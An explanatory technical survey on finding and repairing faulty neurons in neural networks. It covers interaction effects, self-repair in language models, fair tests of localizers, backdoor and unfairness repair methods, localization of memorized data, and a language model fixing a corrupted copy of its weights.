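An engineer who narrows the search to about a dozen neurons can test every combination. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets. It uses three language models with one to two billion weights and questions that require two steps. In one example, the model has to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before giving the final answer, Scar.

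For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. This made the model prefer the first-step answer, such as Simba, for 28 of 32 questions. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect. Part of the effect was disruption, since activations from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably.

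Changing the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. For 17 of the 28 questions, two such subsets had no neuron in common. This matches the AND circuit, in which the original answer depends on both subsets, so changing either is enough. An engineer can then choose the subset that reduces accuracy least.

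Separate subsets were more common when the model only weakly favored the correct answer. They existed for 13 of those 15 questions, compared with 4 of the 13 where it strongly favored the correct answer. Yavuz treats this as exploratory because he chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons (1%) interacted strongly enough to exceed the threshold, which was at least 5% of the whole group's effect. A model that added up the neurons' separate effects and scaled the sum down by about a fifth explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Separate effects may therefore be a reasonable guide for small groups of strong neurons.

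This does not extend to large groups, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons. Suppose that each of 500 neurons has an effect of 1 and that each pair's interaction adds only 0.01. The separate effects add up to 500, but the 124,750 interactions add up to about 1,250. Many interactions too weak to detect individually could produce a gap like the one Vig and colleagues found in GPT-2, where the neurons' joint effect was far larger than the sum of their separate effects.

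The way Yavuz selected the neurons also made strong positive interactions harder to find. Half of each group had the largest measured individual effects, and the other half had the next-largest gradient estimates. The two neurons of an OR circuit score zero on both measures, so they would not have been among the 12. Including neurons that can produce the behaviour when switched on would make it possible to find such pairs.

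## When the network compensates for an altered neuron

Silencing a neuron changes the input to everything after it. Later parts of the network may offset the loss, so the output changes less than the neuron's own contribution would suggest. Researchers who study language models call this "self-repair". It can distort the scores an engineer uses to choose neurons, and it can bring back a fault after the repair.

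### How an effect shrinks on its way to the output

From the running total of its components' outputs, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's score without passing through any later component. Suppose component A has a direct effect of 1, and an engineer silences it:

1. A's contribution disappears from the running total.
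2. Later components receive the changed total as their input.
3. Their outputs shift, which adds 0.7 to the answer's score.
4. The score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

compensation = change in the score − change in A's direct effect

which here is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7.

The 0.7 may come from a backup, a component that contributes nothing while A works but takes over when A is silent. It may also come from a counterweight, a component that normally counteracts A and stops when A is silent.

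| | With a backup | With a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| A's direct effect | 1 | 1 |
| Later component's contribution, normal run | 0 | −0.7 |
| Score, normal run | 1 | 0.3 |
| Later component's contribution, A silenced | 0.7 | 0 |
| Score, A silenced | 0.7 | 0 |
| Fall in the score | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A's total effect is the same in both columns, but if the score measures a fault, silencing A removes the whole fault in the counterweight column and leaves 70% of it in the backup column.

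Normalization is a third source, and it involves no component that responds to A. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Silencing a component usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the total counts for more. If S is the divisor before the change and S′ the divisor after it, and no later component responds, then

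change in the score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the answer's score is 10, the silenced component had a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the component's effect.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first detailed case came from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that three of the 26 attention heads involved, which they called "name movers", copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. They measured performance by the margin, the correct name's score minus the other name's score. When they replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages, the margin fell by only 5%.

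They then searched the altered model for heads with a direct effect on the answer and selected the eight strongest as candidate backups. Four of these closely resembled the name movers. The others behaved differently in the normal model, and two seemed to copy the wrong name. Wang and colleagues also found two candidate counterweights in the same small model, heads that consistently pushed against the correct name.

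They suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that compensation can occur without dropout, by finding it in a seven-billion-weight version of Chinchilla that DeepMind had trained without it. For 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

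The name refers to the Hydra, which grew new heads when someone cut one off, and in some examples a later attention layer did take over. But much of the 70% came from MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer and lowered it less after the intervention. Their share grew with depth, and they produced almost all of the response when McGrath and colleagues altered layer 23 of 32.

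Rushing and Nanda then silenced single attention heads on ordinary text in several models, the largest with seven billion weights. The network compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so silencing a useful head improved the prediction.

They estimated that normalization alone offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because they used only the 2% of tokens where each head mattered most and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. The result also depends on the type of ablation. In one head of a small model, the normalization divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and all of them after zero ablation.

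Part of the remaining compensation came from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated differed between texts. For one head in the small model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

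### Is compensation already there before the intervention?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent self-repair comes from counterweights that already oppose a component in every normal run, and that silencing the component only lifts this opposition. They varied the strength of the intervention because a single ablation compares just two states and so cannot test this claim.

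Four models with seven to nine billion weights (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) classified short statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. In every model, one or two core neurons had a large effect on the verdict. Setting them to the values they had for the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the correct verdict by 53% to 57%.

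Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

They call λ the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the partner's value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two and carries no information about the verdict. At each dose, they measured how much each of 81 later units, mostly single neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. A unit's contribution E is how far the margin fell when they replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement.

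A backup that switches on when the core's signal is lost should give a flat line followed by a jump. Instead, most units followed a nearly straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is the strength of its link to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. They found that 68 of the 81 units had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. In Gemma, one counterweight lowered the margin by 2.1 in the normal run and raised it by about 1.1 when the core had the partner's value.

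Straight lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two doses in between, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted these results better, so the response is only approximately linear. It levelled off beyond λ = −1. The ratio of counterweights to relays is specific to this sample, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outgoing weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong".

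Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because ablation tends to shrink the running total, while swapping in the partner's value does not necessarily do so.

A unit's slope tended to be steeper the more closely its incoming weights matched the core neuron's outgoing weights (a rank correlation of 0.73). An engineer could use this to list likely compensators before running any intervention, although the match does not predict whether a unit opposes or reinforces the core.

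#### What the slope can and cannot distinguish

A negative slope does not prove that a unit opposed the answer in the normal run. Let A vary between 0 and 1, and compare a counterweight with a backup that takes over gradually:

counterweight = −0.7·A

gradual backup = 0.7·(1 − A) = 0.7 − 0.7·A

The slopes are identical. The backup is a constant contribution of 0.7 plus a counterweight, and it looks inactive at A = 1 because the two cancel. The fitted lines include real units that support the answer despite a negative slope. For example, one part of an attention head in Mistral counts as a counterweight, but its line gives a contribution of +0.22 to the correct verdict in the normal run.

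The experiment is therefore good evidence that compensation is gradual and that the connections behind it are always active, but it does not show that all compensating units normally work against the answer. For a repair, the constant push matters most because it remains after A is gone.

The same applies to the name-completion task, where Ahmad and colleagues altered two of the three name movers in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Wang and colleagues had classified five of those seven as backups. The steepest slope was −0.89, for a head already known to suppress the correct name, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two other supposed backups hardly responded.

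#### Ablation as an uncontrolled dose

On this scale, forcing a neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on a faulty input and 4 on its normal partner. Setting it to 4.5 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between the two cases. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −9, far outside the natural range of −1 to 1, so later neurons receive a strong false signal instead of no signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the inputs are balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 for pairs whose activations differ only slightly. Different ways of silencing the same neuron can therefore produce very different amounts of compensation.

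#### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, also found opposition in ordinary runs, but between whole layers. They measured the cosine similarity of neighbouring layers' outputs, which is 1 if the outputs point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. In five of seven model families, the similarity averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers. The pattern was absent early in training and emerged later.

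Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output to between zero and twice its normal size before passing it to the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the scaling. When they removed the output, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing output, as a gradual backup would. They caution that this response may have a separate cause, because the model never runs with a layer missing in normal use.

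The pattern was absent in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues found the first backup heads, so cancellation between neighbouring layers cannot explain compensation in general.

### Searching for hidden backups

A one-at-a-time ranking cannot tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents a way to find such backups. The engineer chooses a primary set P, such as the three name movers, and tests every other component u twice:

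growth(u) = size of u's effect with P removed − size of u's effect with P intact

The size of an effect is the squared change in the model's output scores, with more weight on tokens to which the model gave a high probability. In the first example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 0.7 (before squaring), so it ranks high. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of components, because the method does not test every pair.

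The paper tests the method on the eight known backups among the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone and 76% for a score that used only the effects after removal. The ranking was less accurate at the top, with an average precision of 0.56, where 1 would mean that the eight backups took the first eight places.

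Two controls support the result. Removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage did not reveal the backups (40%, slightly worse than chance). Keeping the normalization divisors at their normal values raised the figure from 94% to 98%, so rescaling did not create the signal.

To test whether the selected heads compensate for the missing name movers, the experimenters removed the name movers and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that they could not respond. The margin fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight known backups and 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely.

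Results outside this task were weaker. The growth score agreed with the measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests on other groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The selected heads completed a known circuit better than random heads in all eight other models, but they did better than the next heads of the same type, a stronger comparison, in only five.

#### Where the two accounts disagree

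*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes compensation as the recruitment of dormant backups, while Ahmad and colleagues describe it as the release of a permanent opposition. Neither description perfectly fits the measurements in GPT-2 small. Before any intervention, the eight known backups had a combined direct effect of +0.57 on the margin, so they were neither dormant nor, as a group, opposed to the answer. Removing the name movers raised this effect to +1.68. This resembles the gradual backup, which has both a negative slope and a push of its own.

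Ranking components by growth score can miss a pure counterweight. Its effect is 0.7 in the normal network and zero once A is silent, so its score is negative and it falls to the bottom of the list. An engineer looking for both kinds of compensation should record each component's signed contribution before and after the change. Measuring that contribution at several doses within the natural range would show whether the component responds gradually or switches on at a threshold.

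### Different neuron sets with the same effect

It is harder to identify the neurons responsible for a behaviour when the network has backups for them, or when separate sets of neurons can each change the behaviour. Yavuz often found such sets in the experiments on two-step questions described earlier. He also tested whether a set selected on one question works on others.

He expressed each effect relative to the clean margin m₀, the margin before the intervention:

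relative effect = (m₀ − margin after the intervention) / m₀

At 1, the two answers are tied, and above 1 the model ranks the alternative higher. The table gives the median effect of patching all 12 selected neurons.

| Model | Effect on the question used for selection | Effect on other two-step questions | Questions with two separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.52 | 0.18 | 3 of 10 |
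| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.89 | 0.09 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.82 | 0.11 | 7 of 8 |

The sets carried over well to new wordings of the same question, where the ranking of all the subsets by effect was almost unchanged (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). The neurons had little effect on different questions of the same form. An engineer who repairs one wrong answer this way can expect the repair to work when the question is reworded, but not to correct similar mistakes about other subjects.

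The count of separate sets may be too low, because Yavuz searched only among 12 neurons per question and may have missed alternatives elsewhere in the model. It could also be too high, since he identified the separate sets by the margin and did not check what the model wrote. The four small sets whose output he did check for the *Lion King* question in Qwen all shared two neurons.

In a fourth model, Qwen3-0.6B, a set of neurons passed several common tests but had nothing to do with the content of the answers. Yavuz selected 12 neurons by their effect on multiple-choice questions about capital cities, then compared zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling. He used a fourth intervention, patching, mainly for the two-step questions.

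Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the margin by 24%. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supplied a constant that later layers relied on, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Resampling from similar inputs revealed this, which comparing the selected neurons with random ones would not have done.

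### Consequences for choosing and checking a repair

Compensation can hide the neuron that contributes most to a fault. In the backup example, A supplies the whole fault, but its total effect is only 0.3. Ranking by total effect would therefore place A below a neuron with a direct effect of 0.5 and no backup. Comparing direct and total effects reveals the compensation, at least in networks with a running total, where the direct effect is easy to calculate.

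A search such as CARE's accounts for some compensation because it runs the whole network with each proposed set of weights and measures the remaining fault. Freezing neurons and testing the result does too. But both methods account only for compensation that occurs on the test inputs. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of compensation and the neurons responsible for it vary between texts, so a fault that disappears on a few hundred test inputs may remain on others where a backup responds more strongly.

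If changing any one of several separate sets of neurons can remove a fault, there may be no single answer to which neurons are faulty. But if a backup neuron takes over for an altered one, the engineer has to change both.

The following checks use the methods above to test a finished repair:

1. Measure every neuron's effect on the fault again in the repaired network, and compare it with the effect before the repair. A neuron whose effect has grown may be a backup. In a network as small as the income classifier, a second round would cost little.
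2. If part of the fault remains, run the repaired network with the suspected backups frozen at the values they had on the same inputs before the repair. If the fault then shrinks, they are helping to sustain it and belong in the next round of repair.
3. Measure the neurons' effects on accuracy again too, because they may depend on neurons that the repair has changed. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that components whose importance depends on others can appear irrelevant or more important than they are.
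4. Test the repair on inputs that played no part in choosing it, including rephrased questions or other versions of a trigger, and look at individual failures as well as the average.

The first check misses backups that can each sustain the fault alone, as in the OR circuit. If the fault persists and no single neuron explains it, the engineer has to silence neurons in groups.

These studies measured compensation only in language models, where later layers take the running total as input and can adjust when something is missing from it. The small classifiers and controllers that CARE repairs may compensate much less. These networks are also small enough that an engineer can run all four checks on every hidden neuron.

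## Whether interventional localization gives more reliable repairs

Most published comparisons of repair methods vary both the localizer, which chooses the neurons, and the optimizer, which changes their weights. They are therefore weak evidence on whether interventions find better neurons to repair than correlational scores, gradients or random choice do.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of localizers would meet five conditions:

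- Every localizer works with the same optimizer, the same number of weights and the same total computing time. The total includes localization, because an engineer who spends nine hours ranking neurons could have spent them searching for weights.
- The experimenter tunes the optimizer's settings separately for each localizer, since settings that suit one set of neurons may be poor for another.
- The final score comes from failures that neither the localizer nor the optimizer has used.
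- The results show the accuracy cost next to the share of the fault removed.
- The comparison includes random neurons and neurons chosen by the gradient of the same fault measure.

Interventional localization should be compared with choosing neurons at random, because a good optimizer can sometimes suppress a fault by editing almost any part of the network, as Wang and Veitch found in a language model. It should also be compared with ranking neurons by gradient, which takes only one backward pass. If ranking them by intervention works no better, the extra computation isn't justified.

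Since overall accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions, the experimenter should also count the new errors that a repair creates.

CARE's own comparison of localizers in 2022 met only some of these conditions. It used settings chosen for CARE and did not test the backdoor repairs on held-out images.

### Sixteen repair methods on the same data

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You et al., 2025) compared 16 methods for repairing ordinary misclassification on five image datasets. Six retrain or fine-tune the whole network, two change particular layers, and eight, including CARE, change selected neurons or weights.

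Earlier researchers had tested these methods on different datasets, and some had used test images to make the repair. You et al. used separate sets of images for making the repair, choosing among repaired versions and running the final test. They ran every method three times, mostly with the settings its inventors recommended.

The study comes closest to swapping only the localizer when it compares CARE with Arachne. Arachne uses gradients to find weights that affect wrong predictions more than right ones. Like CARE, it then searches for new values without gradients, but with a different search algorithm. The table converts the results for the three largest networks into approximate numbers of test images.

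| Dataset | Test images | Errors before repair | CARE: errors fixed | CARE: new errors | Arachne: errors fixed | Arachne: new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5,000 | 689 | 8 | 18 | 37 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10S (some without colour) | 10,000 | 3,446 | 4 | 4 | 148 | 163 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 25,000 | 7,075 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 28 |

Neither CARE nor Arachne helped. On CIFAR-10, CARE created about twice as many errors as it fixed. On ImageNet, it ran for 65 hours and left the network's predictions almost unchanged, while Arachne took less than eight hours. CARE did better on the two smallest networks, which classify handwritten digits and faces. It fixed 12% to 14% of their errors but still created more errors than it fixed.

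You et al. also sorted the methods into groups whose overall results did not differ significantly. CARE and Arachne are in the same group for the share of errors fixed, but CARE is one group lower for accuracy. The groups combine results from all five datasets, which probably hides Arachne's lead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10S. Either way, the study provides no evidence that CARE's causal ranking is better than a gradient for this kind of fault.

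VeRe ranks neurons by calculated bounds on the effect of changing them. Its implementation supports few layer types, so it ran on only one of the five networks. On CIFAR-10 it fixed about four errors and created three.

#### Why the study compares packages

Each method used its own optimizer, and the choice made a large difference. Like Arachne, I-REPAIR uses gradients to find weights that matter more for failures than for correct predictions. It then trains those weights by ordinary gradient descent, whereas Arachne searches for new values. On CIFAR-10, I-REPAIR fixed about 135 errors and created about 368, while Arachne fixed 37 and created 38. The two methods have similar localizers, but their results differed far more than those of CARE and Arachne.

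The same problem affects the study's evidence on correlational scores. GenMuNN ranks weights by a suspiciousness score of the kind used in program debugging and then mutates them at random. On four of the five datasets it fixed no errors and created no new ones, so its conservative optimizer apparently changed no predictions there and would have failed even with a perfect ranking.

#### Retraining as the alternative

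Methods that change the whole network fixed the most errors on average.

| What the method changes | Errors fixed | Relative change in accuracy | Test images that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

These averages make retraining look somewhat better than it was, because they leave out cases in which a method lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Editable Training, a retraining method, did this on three of the five datasets. The exclusions left 63 usable combinations of method and dataset. Only 11 of these fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of the 11 changed the whole network.

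Retraining was sometimes faster than CARE. On ImageNet, the three whole-network methods that worked took between 12 and 35 hours, all less than CARE. But on CIFAR-10, CARE took 20 minutes, while Apricot, which trains 20 additional networks to decide how to adjust the weights, took 227 hours.

The study is a hard test for CARE, which was designed for backdoors, unfairness and safety violations. A backdoor follows one rule, but the 689 errors on CIFAR-10 may have hundreds of different causes, and an average effect over all of them may not identify neurons worth changing. You et al. deliberately left out backdoors and unfairness, so their results are evidence against using CARE as a general repair tool, but they don't test it on the faults it was designed for.

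### A rerun of CARE on backdoors

Sun and colleagues, who did not develop CARE, tested it on backdoors in their 2026 paper on SHARPEN. They planted three kinds of trigger in each of three networks: a block of pixels, a faint watermark and a slight warping of the image. They used 1,000 test images for the repair and measured the result on the rest.

To locate a backdoor, SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in a single backward pass by comparing activations with their values on reference inputs. It works in four steps:

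1. Estimate each neuron's contribution to the attacker's label on a triggered image, both in the attacked network and in a clean copy from before the attack.
2. Score each neuron by the absolute difference between its two contributions.
3. Select the layers with the largest average difference, then the highest-scoring neurons within them.
4. Change the weights of those neurons with an evolutionary search.

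SHARPEN's localizer is closer to the gradient shortcut than to CARE's localizer because it does not force any neuron to a new value. The table gives averages over the three triggers.

| Network | CARE: backdoor removed | CARE: accuracy change | I-REPAIR: backdoor removed | I-REPAIR: accuracy change | SHARPEN: backdoor removed | SHARPEN: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, small photographs | 97.9% | −5.8% | 97.9% | −16.6% | 98.7% | −1.0% |
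| ResNet18, traffic signs | 94.4% | −4.3% | 98.7% | −9.6% | 100.0% | +4.7% |
| VGG16, larger photographs | 0.8% | −2.2% | 91.0% | −43.7% | 91.9% | −5.3% |

On the first two networks, the rerun supports the original claims for CARE. CARE removed almost all of the backdoor's effect on images not used in the repair, and it reduced accuracy much less than the gradient-based I-REPAIR did. It also reduced the success of adversarial attacks by 90% on VGG13 and 96% on ResNet18, with an accuracy loss of about 2% in each case.

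CARE failed completely on VGG16. Localization alone took 34,324 seconds, or about nine and a half hours, compared with 43 seconds on VGG13 and 12 seconds for SHARPEN on VGG16. The photographs used with VGG16 have about 50 times as many pixels as VGG13's images, which slows each of CARE's many runs. The failure may be due to the ranking or to the swarm search that followed. Running SHARPEN's search on the neurons CARE selected would have helped show which.

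The figures need some caution because one entry for another method, INNER, shows an impossible accuracy gain of 19.86% on a network that was already 86.89% accurate.

#### Top-ranked neurons against random ones

Sun and colleagues also kept their own optimizer and varied which neurons it repaired. They compared repairing the top-ranked neurons with repairing the same number of random or bottom-ranked ones.

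| Task | Fault removed: top-ranked | Fault removed: random | Fault removed: bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | 99.12% | 0.51% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial attack, VGG13 | 95.00% | 0.48% | 0.66% |
| Unfairness by race, income classifier | 90.80% | 36.36% | 16.67% |

Accuracy fell by at most about 3% in every case, so repairing the top-ranked neurons did not succeed by damaging the network. Similarly, in CARE's own experiment, repairing random neurons did almost nothing against backdoors but removed much of the unfairness. Two teams with different localizers and optimizers thus found that the choice of neurons matters greatly for removing a backdoor and less for reducing unfairness.

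The neurons SHARPEN selected also worked with another optimizer, which removed 87% of the unfairness in the fairness tasks on average, compared with 78% for the original optimizer, but lost slightly more accuracy. Sun and colleagues did not test their optimizer on neurons chosen by CARE, by a gradient or by activity, so the results show that SHARPEN's ranking is better than chance but not that it is better than one that takes less compute.

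The backdoor results are less useful in practice because they rely on comparing the attacked network with a clean copy. Sun and colleagues created each attacked network by training a clean one for ten more rounds on data that included triggered images. The two copies differ in little except the attack, so comparing them leads almost directly to it. An engineer who downloads a backdoored network usually has no clean copy, and one who does can use it instead of repairing the backdoored network.

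### Planting information in known neurons

The success of a repair is only indirect evidence about its localizer. A more direct test is to put something into neurons that the experimenter has chosen and check whether the localizer finds them. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*

They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% of a language model's MLP neurons at random and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence. Each localizer then selected 0.1% of the neurons in every layer. The table shows what percentage of the planted neurons each localizer found.

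| Localizer | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% |
| Activity | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ablation scores a neuron by how much worse the model recites the sentence when the neuron is set to zero. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from zero to the neurons' actual activations. The activity score multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector. It uses only the target sentence, so it is simpler than a correlational score that compares failures with successes.

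Ablating neurons one at a time identified planted neurons far better than chance, but only about as well as integrated gradients. In Pythia 2.8B, it found fewer of them than the activity score did. This may be because ablation also removes whatever a neuron did before the planting, so neurons important for language in general can rank above the planted ones.

The learned mask was clearly the best method in the two larger models. It multiplies every neuron's activation by a number, and training pushes as many of these numbers towards zero as it can while keeping the model able to recite the sentence. The mask is also an intervention, but Chang and colleagues believe it works better because it acts on all the neurons together. Their explanation fits the examples in which testing neurons one at a time misses those that act jointly.

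All the localizers may be better than these percentages indicate. Chang and colleagues point out that some of the trained neurons may contribute nothing to the memorized sentence, yet a localizer scores lower for leaving them out.

#### Erasing what a model memorized by itself

Chang and colleagues then looked for passages that the models had memorized during normal training, such as poems, software licences and mailing addresses. No one knows where in the models these passages are stored. In every layer except the lowest, they set 0.5% of the neurons to zero and measured how much less accurately the model reproduced the target passage and the other memorized passages.

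| Localizer | GPT-2 XL: target passage | GPT-2 XL: other passages | Pythia 2.8B: target passage | Pythia 2.8B: other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | −57.1% | −4.8% | −53.2% | −10.5% |
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | −46.1% | −4.8% | −25.9% | −2.5% |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8% | −3.4% | −30.3% | −2.1% |
| Activity | −29.5% | −4.7% | −25.5% | −6.1% |
| Random | −0.5% | −0.5% | −0.3% | −0.3% |

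This experiment is close to a fair test. The change is the same for every localizer, no optimizer can compensate for a poor choice of neurons, and the results include side effects and both baselines. However, it lacks held-out failures, because Chang and colleagues measured erasure on the same passage they used to choose the neurons.

Localizing neurons by single-neuron ablation worked better than localizing them by activity. In GPT-2 XL it erased more of the target with about the same side effects, and in Pythia it erased the same amount with less than half the side effects. It had no consistent advantage over integrated gradients, which erased more with smaller side effects in Pythia. The learned mask erased the most, but in Pythia it also did the most damage to other passages.

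Even the best localizers did not isolate one passage from the others. Erasing one mailing address often damaged others, and erasing a quotation also affected quotations from other books. Related passages may share neurons, in which case no localizer could separate them completely. The memories were also spread over many layers. Removing about 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL usually erased more when they came from 47 layers than when they all came from one.

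### Does knowing the location improve the repair?

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details in known weights of two language models. During further training, text about each group of people could change only 5% of the eligible weights, selected at random. They then used several existing methods to make the models forget half of the groups, whose details were in 15% of the eligible weights.

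They scored each weight by how a method changed it, then measured how well the method found the right weights by the probability that a randomly chosen target weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight. Chance gives 0.5. For making the smaller model forget email addresses, the highest value for any existing method was 0.515, from SimNPO, which trains the whole model and has no localizer. Two methods that first choose where to edit did no better. One uses gradients, and the other edits layers that earlier researchers had selected with the help of causal tracing.

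SimNPO nevertheless suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that had the true location. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit to a fact can succeed without targeting where the fact is stored.

The location mattered more for how long the repair lasted. Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the repaired models on other people's details, then asked for the forgotten details up to 200 times per person. The method that used the true location leaked the fewest email addresses, but for phone numbers and driver's licences it was no more resistant than SimNPO.

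The method with the true location also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of location. A cleaner comparison would use the same objective on a random set of weights of the same size.

Other research on removing information from networks is divided on whether localization helps. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to reject the assumption that restricting changes to located weights makes removal more effective. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani (2025) reports that a better localizer improved the trade-off between forgetting and accuracy and worked well with several removal algorithms. The benefit may therefore depend on the localizer and on how the network stores the information.

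### A language model that repaired a damaged copy of itself

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) describes a much simpler planted fault. Fan, He and colleagues took a copy of a language model with 27 billion weights and replaced eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 of 64 with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems, whereas the original solved 58.5%.

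The undamaged model then acted as the repairer. It was told only that some values in the copy were corrupted. It could write code to read and change the copy's weights, and it could run the copy on practice problems, but it could not access the original weights or train the copy.

The repair went through these stages:

1. The model examined the copy's internal states, which grew sharply from layer to layer, and wrongly concluded that the fault was in the earliest layers. Edits there did not help.
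2. It compared the largest weight in each output matrix with that matrix's median weight. In the damaged matrix the ratio was 1,397, and in every other matrix it was at most 162.
3. It limited all weights in the damaged matrix and in 19 matrices from the first 11 layers to 15 times the median.
4. It tested the edited copy on practice problems, found that it had improved and submitted the edit.

Fan and colleagues then applied the parts of this edit separately.

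| Matrices changed | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (damaged copy) | 0% |
| The damaged matrix and 19 others | 33.0% |
| The damaged matrix only | 55.0% |
| The 19 others only | Copy still broken |
| Undamaged original | 58.5% |

The separate tests confirm that the damaged matrix was the cause. Editing 19 healthy matrices as well reduced the benefit from 55 percentage points to 33. The full edit changed 0.013% of the weights in those 20 matrices, so even a very small edit can do a lot of harm in the wrong matrices.

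The repair also carried over to questions about images, although the model had tested its edit only on written mathematics. On six sets of these questions, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the original's. This is strong evidence that the edit removed the fault instead of adapting the copy to the practice problems.

However, this is not evidence for ranking neurons by intervention. The model found the matrix from the sizes of its weights, without forcing any activation. Interventions helped reject wrong guesses and confirm the cause afterwards.

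### Why a planted cause is easier to find

The corrupted matrix was easy to recognize because its weights were abnormally large, but training leaves no such sign. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the weights that held the planted personal details. It scored 0.485, barely above the 0.438 expected from guessing. An engineer looking for a learned fault therefore has to study what the network does rather than rely on unusual weights.

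Noise also has no useful function, so an engineer can suppress it with little effect on correct predictions. But a neuron that contributes to a learned fault may also be needed for correct predictions, as the overlap between memorized passages in the experiments of Chang and colleagues suggests. In that case, the optimizer must still separate the two functions, which is hard even when localization is perfect.

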